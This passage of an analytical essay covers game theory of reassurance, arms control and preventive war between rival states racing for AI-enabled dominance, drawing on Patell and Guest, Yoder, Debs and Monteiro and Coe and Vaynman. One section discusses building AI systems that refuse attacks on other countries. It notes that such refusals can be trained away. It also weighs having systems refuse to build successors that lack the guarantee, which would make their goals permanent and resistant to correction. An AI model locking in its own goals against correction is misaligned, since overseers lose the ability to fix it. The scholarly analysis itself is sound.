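With sunk and installment costs, A is still 60 better off exploiting its lead than holding back, just as it would be without a signal. Tying-hands and reducible costs remove this incentive if they are at least as large as the gain from domination.

Patell and Guest find one case in which tying hands does reveal A's type. An aggressive A may be so afraid of B catching up that it would rather fight now than leave its lead unused. If the penalty is at least 70, such an A also prefers fighting now to accepting the penalty and then exploiting its lead, so only a restrained A would accept the penalty.

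### Who would impose the penalty?

Governments usually bind themselves by making a public promise, so that voters and other states will think worse of them if they break it. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough to restrain a dominant state. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States benefits. Other states can usually retaliate in later dealings, but a dominant state may no longer need them. It would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have prospered peacefully, but probably not enough to deter it.

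The experimental evidence is mixed. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that the prospect of reputational damage can make assurances credible. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) cites other experiments, which found that broken assurances bring weaker penalties than broken threats, or none at all. But the disagreement may not matter much here, because a penalty large enough to deter a broken assurance in an ordinary dispute could be far smaller than the gain from domination.

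Yoder gives a further reason why reassuring a rival is harder than threatening it. A state that means to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on a threat, since it expects to carry the threat out. But the most prominent ways of showing peaceful intentions, such as cutting forces, leave an honest state more exposed to third parties. Honest states may therefore send only weak signals, which dishonest ones can easily copy.

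Buying only defensive weapons doesn't fully solve this problem. If offensive weapons are more efficient, a peaceful state pays extra for its protection. If defensive weapons are more efficient, many hostile states will choose them anyway, so B learns little from the choice.

Patell and Guest also suggest domestic changes that would make a breach harder to carry out. The United States could, for example, promote officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, or give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. Such rules would need careful wording. An American bill from 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week, but a strike with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon. New rules about such weapons could also alarm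 rivals by suggesting that the weapons were coming. Patell and Guest expect each of these measures to be inadequate alone but think several together might be enough.

### When A's aims change

Patell and Guest show how changing aims could undermine a signal. They suppose that a restrained A may turn aggressive before it becomes dominant. B attacks if it thinks the chance of this is greater than what it would lose from war divided by what it would lose from being exploited. In the example, this threshold is 10/100, or 10 per cent.

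However, a large enough penalty already protects B against this change. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 60 and domination is worth 60 to an aggressive A, B is no worse off if A turns aggressive. The 10 per cent limit matters only if A might come to value domination at more than the penalty. If a new government valued it at 90, a penalty of 60 would not deter it, but one of 100 still would. A large margin therefore protects B against changes in A's aims as well as uncertainty about its present ones. But B can't know how large the margin should be, because nobody has yet seen how a government behaves with that much power.

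### Giving up the option

A foreclosure guarantee is an act that makes it impossible or very difficult for A to exploit its lead. In the running example, A might publish every flaw that its intrusion method uses so that B could repair its networks. With a complete guarantee, the aims of A's current and later governments wouldn't matter, and the guarantee wouldn't have to be stronger if domination became more valuable.

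The guarantee also wouldn't have to be perfect. If B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A is aggressive, a guarantee that fails one time in four leaves a 7.5 per cent risk of exploitation, which is low enough for B to wait. If B were sure that A would be aggressive by then, B would accept a failure rate of up to 10 per cent.

Patell and Guest describe two ways a leader in AI could bind itself. A developer could build systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyber-attacks. Or it could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even when their operator asks. A developer could attempt the second by writing respect for sovereignty into a model specification, a document that sets out how it wants its system to behave.

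Both versions have serious problems. Dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general progress, so a developer would have to remove them deliberately. Developers also can't yet make systems refuse reliably, and anyone who controls a system's internal parameters can easily undo the training that makes it refuse. A system that refuses to design weapons may still make discoveries in physics or biology that people can turn into weapons. Preventing that could mean giving up much useful research.

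Perhaps the hardest problem is that AI systems help to build their successors. A guarantee about one system is worth little if that system can help build another without it. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to refuse to help build a successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee. But researchers want to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this requirement would, by design, make some of the system's goals permanent. The same technique could also make malicious goals permanent, so A would be reassuring B by accepting a new danger to them both.

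### Deposits held abroad

A could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party, C, and lose them if it broke its promise. In the game, a deposit of 60 would be enough to deter an aggressive A. Escrow doesn't depend on anyone being angry about a broken promise. Patell and Guest consider it one of the more promising forms of costly signal, but also highly speculative.

The first question is when A gets its assets back. If C returns them on a fixed date, A can attack B the next day. Patell and Guest suggest that A keep a large number of computing chips in C's territory and use them remotely for ordinary work. C would never have to return the chips, but it could seize or destroy them after a breach. Alternatively, C could return the deposit a fixed time after A reached some level of AI capability. That would protect B only for a while, but it might be enough if B used the time to catch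 up.

The deposit must also stay large enough. Chips worth 60 today may be worth much less to A after a few years of rapid growth, while domination may be worth more. A could increase the deposit as its economy grew, or deposit things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. But losing these artefacts might not deter a government willing to conquer another country.

The weakest point is that A might take the deposit back by force. C could try to destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on B, so A would have to strike both at once. That would be harder than attacking B alone, but A's intrusion method might let it disable C's controls and B's defences at the same time. The deposit is therefore least secure when A has a decisive advantage, which is when B most needs it.

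### Defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of active shields, weapons with built-in limits on their offensive use. One kind would fire only after detecting an enemy attack, and another would switch off on entering a rival's territory. The permissive action links on nuclear weapons offer some precedent, but they restrict individuals, not the state.

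Such weapons would reassure B only if they made up enough of A's arsenal, since A could attack with the rest. B would also have to believe that A couldn't remove the limits or build replacements that lacked them. The weapons would also need a system for detecting attacks that neither side could fool. A might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, while B might try to hide a real attack to keep them locked. A limit based on location is easier to build because the weapon only has to determine where it is.

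With automatic penalties, some of A's assets would lock or break down if sensors detected a first strike by A. For example, a switch might cut the power to A's military data centres. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, if a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

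The punishment appeals to B because it doesn't depend on B surviving to impose it. The main danger is a false alarm, which B might cause deliberately by forging evidence of an attack. Suppose the penalty is 60 and the chance of a false alarm is 2 per cent a year. After about nine years, A's expected loss from false alarms reaches 10, as much as it would lose in the war it was trying to avoid. Giving a person a veto would reduce this risk, but a dominant A could put pressure on that person. A could also build new systems that weren't connected to the switch.

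### Letting a hostile rival reveal itself

B can also make A's signals more informative. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, considers a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising rival's goals conflict with its own. A hostile riser has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, which makes cooperation hard to interpret. Yoder finds that limited containment, meaning opposition short of war, gives a hostile riser less reason to pretend. In the model, the riser's cooperation is then informative enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war, even when the shift in power is large.

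Using the earlier numbers, suppose an aggressive A could gain 20 by seizing the strait this year, but doing so would reveal its aims and lead B to stop its rise completely. If A leaves the strait alone, it can expect to dominate B later and gain 60, so it waits. Now suppose B slows A's progress whatever A does, for instance by restricting its supply of chips, and A's chance of becoming dominant if it waits falls to 30 per cent. Waiting is then worth 18, less than the 20 from seizing the strait, so an aggressive A seizes it. B can therefore infer that A is restrained if it leaves the strait alone.

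In Yoder's later article, the declining state must contain the riser even when the riser cooperates. A hostile riser then has less reason to pretend to be friendly, because it will meet some opposition anyway. Yoder adds a second method in *The Uncertainty of Decline*, in which the declining state withdraws from a region and sees how the riser behaves there. Historical cases largely support both ideas, but they also suggest that leaders mostly hadn't realised how much these policies could teach them. Schram and Yoder find in *Putting Yourself Out There* that the option of a limited response prevents war and lets the riser show its preferences by holding back.

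These results challenge the view that shifting power makes preventive war unavoidable even between states with compatible goals. According to Yoder, such a war is rational only when the declining state knows that the riser's goals are incompatible with its own. But the method helps B only if A's aims stay roughly the same as A grows stronger. It also works less well when the prize is very large. If domination were worth 600 instead of 60, B would have to cut A's chance of it to about 3 per cent before an aggressive A preferred the strait. Containment that strict would hardly be limited, and it would also hurt a restrained A.

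### Commitments that B can't see

A may be more tightly bound than B realises. For example, its generals may have secretly agreed to resign if A attacks B. Economic theory gives some reason to think such hidden constraints won't help A much. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies borrowers who can either repay a loan or let a court seize their assets. Borrowers with more to lose can credibly promise to repay more, but lenders can't see what each borrower owns.

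In Li's example, a borrower gains 2 for every 1 invested and owes the investor the original sum plus interest. An investment of size i costs the investor i + i²/2. An investor who is sure of repayment at interest rate r therefore earns ri − i²/2, which is largest when i = r. The borrower then keeps r − r², so its best rate is 0.5, at which it owes 0.75 and keeps 0.25. A borrower whose assets are worth only 0.1 can credibly promise a rate of at most about 0.09, which leaves it with about 0.08.

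When investors can't tell the two borrowers apart, the only stable result is for both to offer terms that even the poor borrower would honour, which leaves each with 0.08. Suppose instead that both offer a rate of 0.5 and the investor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the borrower is rich. The investor puts in 0.2, the rich borrower repays and keeps 0.1, and the poor one defaults. If the rich borrower offered a rate just below 0.2 and the investor trusted the offer, the investor would put in nearly 0.2 and the rich borrower would keep about 0.16. The poor borrower wouldn't make that offer, because it never pays the interest and would only receive slightly less money. The investor should therefore trust the new offer, so the rich borrower would switch to it. But this arrangement can't last either, because the poor borrower would then copy the offer rather than settle for 0.08.

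If the same reasoning applies to A and B, and B thinks a breach might cost A as little as 10, B would trust A only as much as a cost of 10 justifies, even if the true cost is 60. Li concludes that disclosure helps only when it raises the worst case. Evidence that the cost is probably 60 would change nothing, but with proof that it is at least 40, B would trust A as much as a cost of 40 justifies. If the worst case is bad enough and B can refuse to deal, there may be no agreement.

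This is stricter than the game of reassurance, in which B waits as long as the overall risk is below 10 per cent. Li's result also depends on the investor drawing fairly subtle inferences from offers it hasn't seen before, which a frightened government might not do. The model covers only a single deal, and Li notes that earlier models of repeated relationships gave the opposite result, so hidden commitment may be worth more between long-standing rivals. Still, A has good reason to bind itself in ways that B can see.

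### One side's pledge and a mutual agreement

Patell and Guest study a pledge by the United States alone and leave agreements between several countries to future research. In their game, A accepts a penalty because B will otherwise attack. If B were too weak or too cautious to attack, an aggressive A would have no reason to accept one. A mutual agreement would give A a second reason to accept penalties, because they would also bind B if B came out ahead.

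As in the argument from taking turns, both sides should want such limits while their chances of winning are similar, even if neither could threaten a preventive attack. Suppose both are aggressive, so that the winner gains 60 and the loser loses 100. A would then want the agreement only if it thought its chance of winning was below 62.5 per cent. If A were restrained instead, it would want the agreement unless it was certain of winning, because it would gain nothing from dominating and could still be dominated.

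A mutual agreement is also harder to set up. Both sides must install the locks or hand over the deposits, although only the winner's will ever matter. They must also agree on what counts as a breach, and Patell and Guest point out that each side has an incentive to argue for tests it secretly knows how to fool. A can make a one-sided pledge without this negotiation. But once B knows that A can bind itself, B may press for promises that go well beyond leaving B in peace.

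## Does not knowing who is stronger help or harm?

In most of the models so far, A and B know how strong each of them is. In the running example they don't, and A can't solve this by telling B its strength, since B has little reason to believe it. People who study war usually regard this ignorance as dangerous, while some who study technology races find that it makes both sides more careful. This disagreement bears on whether A and B should learn more about each other before they sign the pact.

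### When both sides expect to win

Suppose that a war over the strait would cost each side a tenth of what the strait is worth. A puts its own chance of winning at qA, so it rejects any share below qA − 0.1. B puts its own chance at qB and rejects any share below qB − 0.1. Both can get their minimum only if the two minimums add up to no more than the whole. With cA and cB as the two costs, measured as shares of the stake, acceptable terms exist only if

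qA + qB − 1 ≤ cA + cB.

If both governments put their own chance at 55 per cent, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.2, so both would accept any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55. If both put it at 70 per cent, the left side is 0.4. Each then insists on at least 0.6, so no division satisfies both.

This is usually called mutual optimism. Fearon doubts that it explains much by itself, because two sensible governments looking at the same evidence should reach similar estimates. The optimism lasts only if each government knows something that it can't or won't reveal. For example, A may have watched its method work in tests, while B has quietly moved its command systems to equipment that A has never seen.

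Pessimistic mistakes about the chance of winning make a deal easier. If each government puts its own chance at 30 per cent, both would accept any share for A between 0.2 and 0.8. So ignorance of the other side's strength doesn't always make war more likely, but nobody can ensure that the mistakes will be pessimistic.

War also doesn't require both sides to be optimistic. Suppose A knows whether it would win 40 or 80 per cent of the time and B doesn't. With the same costs, a weak A accepts a share of 0.3 and a strong A accepts nothing below 0.7. If B offers 0.7, it keeps 0.3 for certain. If B offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when A is weak, but when A is strong it gets a war worth only 0.1 to it. The low offer is better for B on average unless B thinks the probability that A is strong is above two thirds. B may therefore knowingly run a large risk of war.

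The limits in a pact of restraint are terms of this kind, so ignorance about strength can prevent agreement on them too.

Better information would help here, but Lindsey (2016) finds that, under broad conditions, states neither disclose information about themselves nor gather it about their opponents. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori argue that states keep their strength private to get better bargains, even when this makes war more likely.

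### When A may be arming in secret

Powell's argument about shifting power takes A's rise as given, whereas Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, treat it as a decision that A makes. If B can see that decision perfectly, there is no war, however large the shift would have been. B can threaten to attack as soon as a programme begins, so A doesn't waste money on one. War becomes possible when B might miss a programme.

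In the simplest version of the model, A can pay k for a programme that will raise what it can demand next period by v, in today's terms. If A has a programme, B receives a warning with probability s. If A has none, B never receives a warning. B then either makes A an offer or attacks, which stops the programme but wastes c. Peace is certain in any of these cases:

- v is no more than k, so the programme isn't worth its cost.
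- v is no more than c, so B would rather live with a stronger A than fight.
- (1 − s)v is no more than k, so B catches programmes too often for A to risk one.

If none of these holds, neither side can behave predictably. A would start a programme if B were sure that it had none, because B would then leave it alone. But if B were sure that A had a programme, it would attack, and A would gain nothing by paying for one. In equilibrium, A sometimes starts a programme and B sometimes attacks without any warning.

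The table works this out for k = 0.1, c = 0.2 and v = 0.4.

| Chance that B detects a programme | Chance that A has one | Chance that B attacks | Share of attacks on an A with no programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | none |

Raising B's chance of detecting that A is arming from zero to 70 per cent reduces the chance of war only from 75 to 62 per cent, because A arms more often when B is less likely to attack after detecting nothing. Raising it to 75 per cent eliminates the danger of war. Moderately reliable intelligence therefore reduces the danger much less than its accuracy suggests, although it does make B less likely to attack an A that has not armed.

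Patience alone does not solve this problem, though it helps sustain cooperation in many repeated games. Debs and Monteiro also study a version that goes on indefinitely, in which B can pay A a little in every period not to arm. Those payments give B a reason to attack, since a war would disarm A for a while and save B the money. A patient A also wants larger payments, because the strength it is giving up would have lasted. With the numbers above and very patient states, if an attack would stop A from arming for four periods, a steady bargain holds only if B would detect at least 90 per cent of programmes. If an attack would stop A for nine periods, B would have to detect at least 95 per cent.

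### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, apply the argument to the American-led invasion. They think the United States invaded mainly to stop a suspected nuclear programme. Nuclear weapons would have protected Saddam Hussein from American attempts to remove him, whereas a war against a non-nuclear Iraq looked easy to win after the victory of 1991. The attacks of September 2001 made the American government trust its intelligence agencies less and fear an undetected bomb more. UN inspectors returned to Iraq after nearly four years away, but their results were ambiguous. It became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction only after the invasion.

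The argument may also explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which really did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could do terrible damage to American allies with ordinary artillery, so the losses from a war would have been high (a high c in the model). The same artillery already limited what the United States could do to North Korea, so a bomb would have changed less (a low v).

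The political scientist David Lake, replying on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, agrees with much of this account but thinks it leaves out the most important things. He grants that it is hard to prove one has no programme, but says Saddam hardly tried. Saddam deliberately kept people guessing because he also wanted to deter Iran and a possible revolt by Iraq's Shia majority. Lake also questions whether there was much uncertainty, since practically everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. He adds that the administration ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterwards, which a rational attacker would have counted.

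Debs and Monteiro answer the point about audiences by noting that Saddam had been addressing several of them for more than a decade, so this can't have caused the war in 2003. That seems fair about the timing, but it explains less well why he continued with an invasion approaching. They suggest he hoped that Russia or France would prevent the invasion, or that American casualties would turn the public against it.

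Lake's point about conviction is harder to answer. In the model, a warning never occurs unless a programme exists, so B attacks by mistake only when it has received no warning. In 2003, however, the American government believed it had considerable evidence of an Iraqi programme. One could add false alarms to the model, but the more important problem may be that governments discount evidence against what they already believe, and better inspections would help less with that.

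Lake's remark about audiences also applies to A and B. Even if A is willing to show B that its method is years from working, it may keep this secret so that a third state, C, doesn't find out. B would then see the secrecy and draw the wrong conclusion. The danger is somewhat different under a pact that leaves research free, since B already knows that A is working on the method but doesn't know how close A is.

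*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models this situation. Each side has some chance of obtaining a new weapon in any period, and can stop the other from trying only by going to war. The decision to fight then depends on the shift in power that each side expects, which may differ greatly from the actual shift. War is more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and lasting.

### When the lead might be permanent

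A may also not know how long its lead would last. In the earlier example, rivals take turns, the discount factor is 0.9, and the follower loses twice what the leader gains (l = 2g). If the lead survives each period with probability p = 0.8, a breach is worth about −1.7g to A and restraint is worth 0, so A keeps its promise.

Now suppose A thinks p is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.0, so the average is still 0.8. A breach is worth −3.2g if p is 0.6 and 10g if p is 1.0. Its average value is about 3.4g, so A breaks its promise.

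This is because the value of a breach rises slowly, then very steeply as the lead approaches permanence. Uncertainty across the lower part of the range does little to weaken restraint. If p were equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, a breach would still be worth about −1.2g. But if A is otherwise sure that p is 0.8, restraint fails once there is about a 15 per cent chance that a breach would make A's lead permanent. More patience raises that threshold, but never above one third when l = 2g.

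Not knowing whether its lead is permanent makes A more likely to keep its promise to B when permanent leads look unlikely, and less likely when they look fairly likely. Suppose the chance of permanence is 10 per cent. A keeps its promise if it never learns whether its lead is permanent, but breaks it one time in ten if it learns before deciding. At a chance of 30 per cent, A always breaks its promise if it doesn't know, and breaks it three times in ten if it does.

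In the second situation, B wants to prove that it could recover from an attack. But B would claim this whether or not it was true, and if B showed A its backup systems, A would learn what to destroy.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

The best-known argument on the other side is about accidents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose precautions of 0.7, for example, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Enmity measures how bad it is to lose, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

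With two teams and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows neither team's capability expects to win half the time. Cutting precautions slightly would add only a little to that chance and make every victory more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When both capabilities are public, the teams take risks if they are close in capability.

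Armstrong and colleagues find that complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. But knowing less isn't always safer. If enmity is 0.5 and capability matters little (µ = 0.5), the chance of disaster is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when both teams' capabilities are public.

These figures cover only accidents, and even a careful race can end with the winner conquering the loser. But in the model, a pact of restraint also reduces the danger of an accident. It lowers enmity, because losing is less bad if the winner will leave the loser alone, and halving enmity cuts the danger nearly in half in both cases that had any. So a promise that A and B both believe makes the race safer, whatever they know about each other.

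In this model the side with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the result. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance nearly guarantees victory, and measure decisiveness with a number m. A side that is 0.5 ahead wins about 62 per cent of the time when m is 1 and about 95 per cent when m is 6.

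Disclosing capabilities now leads close rivals to cut corners, but it eases the pressure to do so on rivals that are far apart. In the main example, with high enmity, disclosure makes disaster more likely than when each side knows only its own capability, but only if m is above about 6. Below that, disclosure makes the race safer because luck gives close rivals less reason to cut corners. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge throughout.

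Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical races. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Disclosure would presumably have calmed this race, but it sped up the race to launch satellites. The American government had underestimated Soviet progress in space and wasn't hurrying until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear bombs so secretly that no neighbour tried to follow.

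The cases are good illustrations but weak evidence. There is about one for each combination of secrecy and distance, and South Africa had no comparable rival to race against. In the missile case, the risk was a large build-up rather than the kind of accident in the model. Still, the cases make it hard to argue that either openness or secrecy is safer in general.

### Threats too doubtful to attack over

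B's ignorance may also protect A from a preventive attack. Patell and Guest point out that America's rivals might doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would abuse one. In their game of reassurance, with the numbers used earlier, B attacks if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 10 per cent. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the method can work, a 50 per cent chance that A will finish it first, and a 30 per cent chance that A would then exploit its lead. The combined chance is 7.5 per cent, so B waits. If B knew that A was about to succeed, it would put the chance at 30 per cent and attack.

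B may also expect A's lead to be temporary. B then needs reassurance only until it catches up, which is easier to provide than a permanent guarantee. But if A is also unsure how long its lead will last, it may be tempted to try to make it permanent.

The United States may have been in B's position after 1945. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, yet he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme. Bas and Coe suggest that this was partly because the American government expected its monopoly to last well beyond 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Other historians emphasise that the United States was unprepared for war or had moral objections to starting one. If Bas and Coe are right, a mistake about the rival's progress helped to keep the peace, but an equally large mistake in the opposite direction would have strengthened the case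 for attacking.

Doubt protects A less when B has more to lose from exploitation. If B would lose 1,000 from exploitation instead of 100, and would still lose 10 from war, it attacks at any risk above 1 per cent. Debs and Monteiro describe American thinking after September 2001 similarly, citing the doctrine attributed to Vice President Cheney that the government should treat some very unlikely dangers as certain. A government that fears for its survival may reason the same way and attack unless it is almost certain that the threat is not real.

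### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

The argument for ignorance looks strongest when rivals are deciding whether to sign. In the earlier example of two aggressive rivals, each wants a binding agreement against domination if it thinks its chance of winning is below 62.5 per cent. Both therefore sign if neither has any idea who is ahead.

Bas and Coe also find that, before either side has a new weapon, war is more likely if one side has a better chance of getting it. Among the Maori of New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, for example, a tribe got muskets when a European ship happened to land nearby. Tribes that got muskets early often tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none, which Bas and Coe attribute partly to fear that the unarmed tribes would soon get them too. Equally placed tribes would have had to make an agreement before the first ship landed.

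But the result at signing depends on both sides being ignorant of the same things. Suppose instead that each government knows its own research progress but not the other's. Each side's progress is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and whoever is further ahead wins. A government at 0.5 would win half the time, so it seems to have good reason to sign.

However, its signature matters only if the other side also signs. Governments above 0.625 are too confident to sign, so willingness to sign is evidence that a government is behind, and a willing partner must be below 0.625. Against such a partner, a government at 0.5 wins 80 per cent of the time, so it no longer wants the agreement. Neither does any other government above about 0.39. The same reasoning then applies to the governments that are left, and in the end nobody signs.

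This example is extreme. Every government signs if luck matters enough that the side further ahead wins no more than 62.5 per cent of the time. A restrained government will still sign unless it is sure to win. Real governments may also not follow the reasoning all the way through. But the example helps to explain why the two literatures disagree, since somebody usually has private information in the models of war and nobody does in the safest version of the race models.

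Shared ignorance probably doesn't last. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, and American research was secret. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. As each laboratory learns about its own progress before others do, shared ignorance becomes private information. A and B then face mutual optimism and suspicions of hidden progress, so if they are going to agree on limits, they should do it early.

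But signing early doesn't solve the problem of duration, because before the method exists, A and B are also unlikely to know whether the first to use it could make its lead permanent.

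## Can a breach be detected when strength cannot be measured?

B may be able to tell whether A is complying even if it can't measure A's strength, because much of the evidence of an intrusion is on B's side of the border. B can record the traffic on its own networks without A's permission.

Strength and conduct aren't fully separate, though. A's strength in this race is its ability to get into B's networks, and a better method probably leaves fewer traces. So if B doesn't know how good A's method is, it doesn't know what share of intrusions its records would reveal. B may also blame A for an accident or a third state's actions, so the pact has to work despite missed breaches and false accusations.

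### Cooperation despite false alarms

Cartels have the same problem. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean that a firm cheated or only that demand fell. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then restrict output again.

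A firm that produces a little more than its share earns more now but makes a price war more likely. With a suitable trigger price and a long enough price war, cheating doesn't pay, so nobody cheats. Price wars still break out, because demand sometimes falls by itself. The firms in the model can work out that nobody had a reason to cheat, so they know that low demand caused the low price. They start a price war anyway, because cheating would start to pay if they ever let a low price pass.

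Green and Porter think that American railways behaved like this in the 1880s. Porter's estimates imply roughly one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks. In the model, these price wars help to sustain a cartel, though people had usually taken them as a sign that it was collapsing. By the same reasoning, an occasional breakdown between A and B wouldn't show that their pact had failed. But a price war costs a railway only some profit. If A and B suspend their pact, the leader can exploit its lead and may use the time to make it permanent.

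### What poor evidence costs

The basic condition for restraint assumed that B notices every breach and never raises a false alarm. Suppose instead that B raises an alarm with probability d if A breaches and with probability f if A complies. Restraint is worth r per period, as before, and any alarm ends the agreement for good. While both sides comply, the agreement is worth

V = r + δ(1 − f)V, which gives V = r/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

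A breach raises the chance of losing the agreement from f to d. It doesn't pay if its gain G satisfies

G ≤ δ(d − f)r/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

The table gives the largest gain that the agreement can deter when r = 1 and δ = 0.9.

| Chance that a breach causes an alarm | No false alarms | False alarms in 5% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.9 |

False alarms also limit the gains that patience can deter. Without them, sufficiently patient parties can deter any one-time gain, even if B catches only a fifth of breaches. With false alarms in 5 per cent of periods and d at 0.5, the largest gain they can deter never rises above 9, however close the discount factor is to 1. The agreement lasts only 20 periods on average, even if both sides keep it. Stafford and Trager's sharing agreement could likewise end through bad luck alone.

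Ending the agreement for good is wasteful when a breach isn't very tempting. Suppose a breach gains 1.5 and d is 0.5. The permanent penalty deters gains of up to 2.8, but false alarms reduce the value of the agreement from 10 to 6.9. If both sides instead suspend the agreement for six periods after an alarm and then resume it, the penalty still deters gains of up to about 1.6, and the agreement is worth about 8.3. A milder penalty always deters less, so it suits minor breaches, such as A reading B's mail, better than serious ones, such as A attacking B's power grid.

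B could also keep the harsh penalty but demand better evidence before using it. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes the economist Pearce as saying that reacting lightly to a wider range of evidence usually does worse, because weak evidence is a poor guide to whether behaviour was good or bad. Suppose that, by ignoring weak evidence, B cuts false alarms from 5 to 1 per cent while its chance of catching a breach falls only from 50 to 40 per cent. Permanent collapse would then deter gains of up to 3.2 and the agreement would be worth 9.2, both higher than before. Milder penalties are most useful when B can't separate strong evidence from weak in this way.

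A and B must also agree on whether there has been an alarm. The railways could all see the same price, but B's network records are private, and A may not believe them. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) describes a result by Kandori and Matsushima in which players with private evidence can still cooperate by reporting it to each other. The rules keep the reports honest by making each player's payoff independent of its own report. That would be difficult here, because if B reports a breach and the pact ends, B loses the pact's benefits too. B may therefore keep quiet about small breaches, and A can take advantage of this.

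### When inspection exposes weaknesses

B could get better evidence by sending inspectors to A. A pact that covers only the use of the method might not need inspectors, but one that also limits research or preparations for an attack probably would. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, doubt that fear of secret cheating can explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, since a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. They argue that the main difficulty is that the inspectors would also see other things.

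In their model, one state may build a weapon secretly, and the other may respond with an attack or an arms build-up. Both would rather make a deal, but it has to meet requirements for transparency and security. Transparency means that the monitoring state is likely enough to catch cheating that the other state is deterred from it. Security means that the monitoring state doesn't learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal.

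Here is an invented example. A and B have 10 to divide. If B attacks without having inspected A, B ends up with 4.5 and A with 4, so the most that B will leave A under a deal is 5.5. A secret programme costs A 0.1 and has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding by the next period, when A could secure 8. If it hasn't succeeded by then, B detects it with probability q and attacks. With δ = 0.9, A complies if

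0.9 × [0.3 × (8 − 5.5) − 0.7 × q × (5.5 − 4)] ≤ 0.1,

so q has to be at least about 0.61. If B's spies and satellites are that good, A and B don't need inspectors.

Suppose the spies aren't good enough but inspectors would detect 70 per cent of programmes. The deal would work if the inspectors learned nothing else, or if they learned just enough about A's defences to raise B's prospects in a war from 4.5 to 4.7, at A's expense. But if what they learned raised B's prospects to 5, B would attack unless the deal gave it at least 5. A could get about 5.1 by expelling the inspectors and openly starting a programme. No deal could satisfy both sides, because together they would need more than the 10 available. More thorough inspections would catch more cheating, but they would also reveal more to B.

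Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed any cheating but nothing else, a deal would always be possible, even if the weapon were decisive and A could build it quickly. Such inspections would alert B as soon as A began a programme, so B could respond just as it would have without a deal. The deal would therefore leave B militarily no worse off and save both sides the cost of an arms race. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both sides can arm. Their model has no false alarms, but they note that a high rate of false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, as in the worked example above.

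### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq, where they disagree with both earlier explanations. Debs and Monteiro thought inspections couldn't prove that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that American-led investigators established the truth at modest cost after the invasion. Lake thought Saddam kept people guessing partly to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for this and considerable evidence against it.

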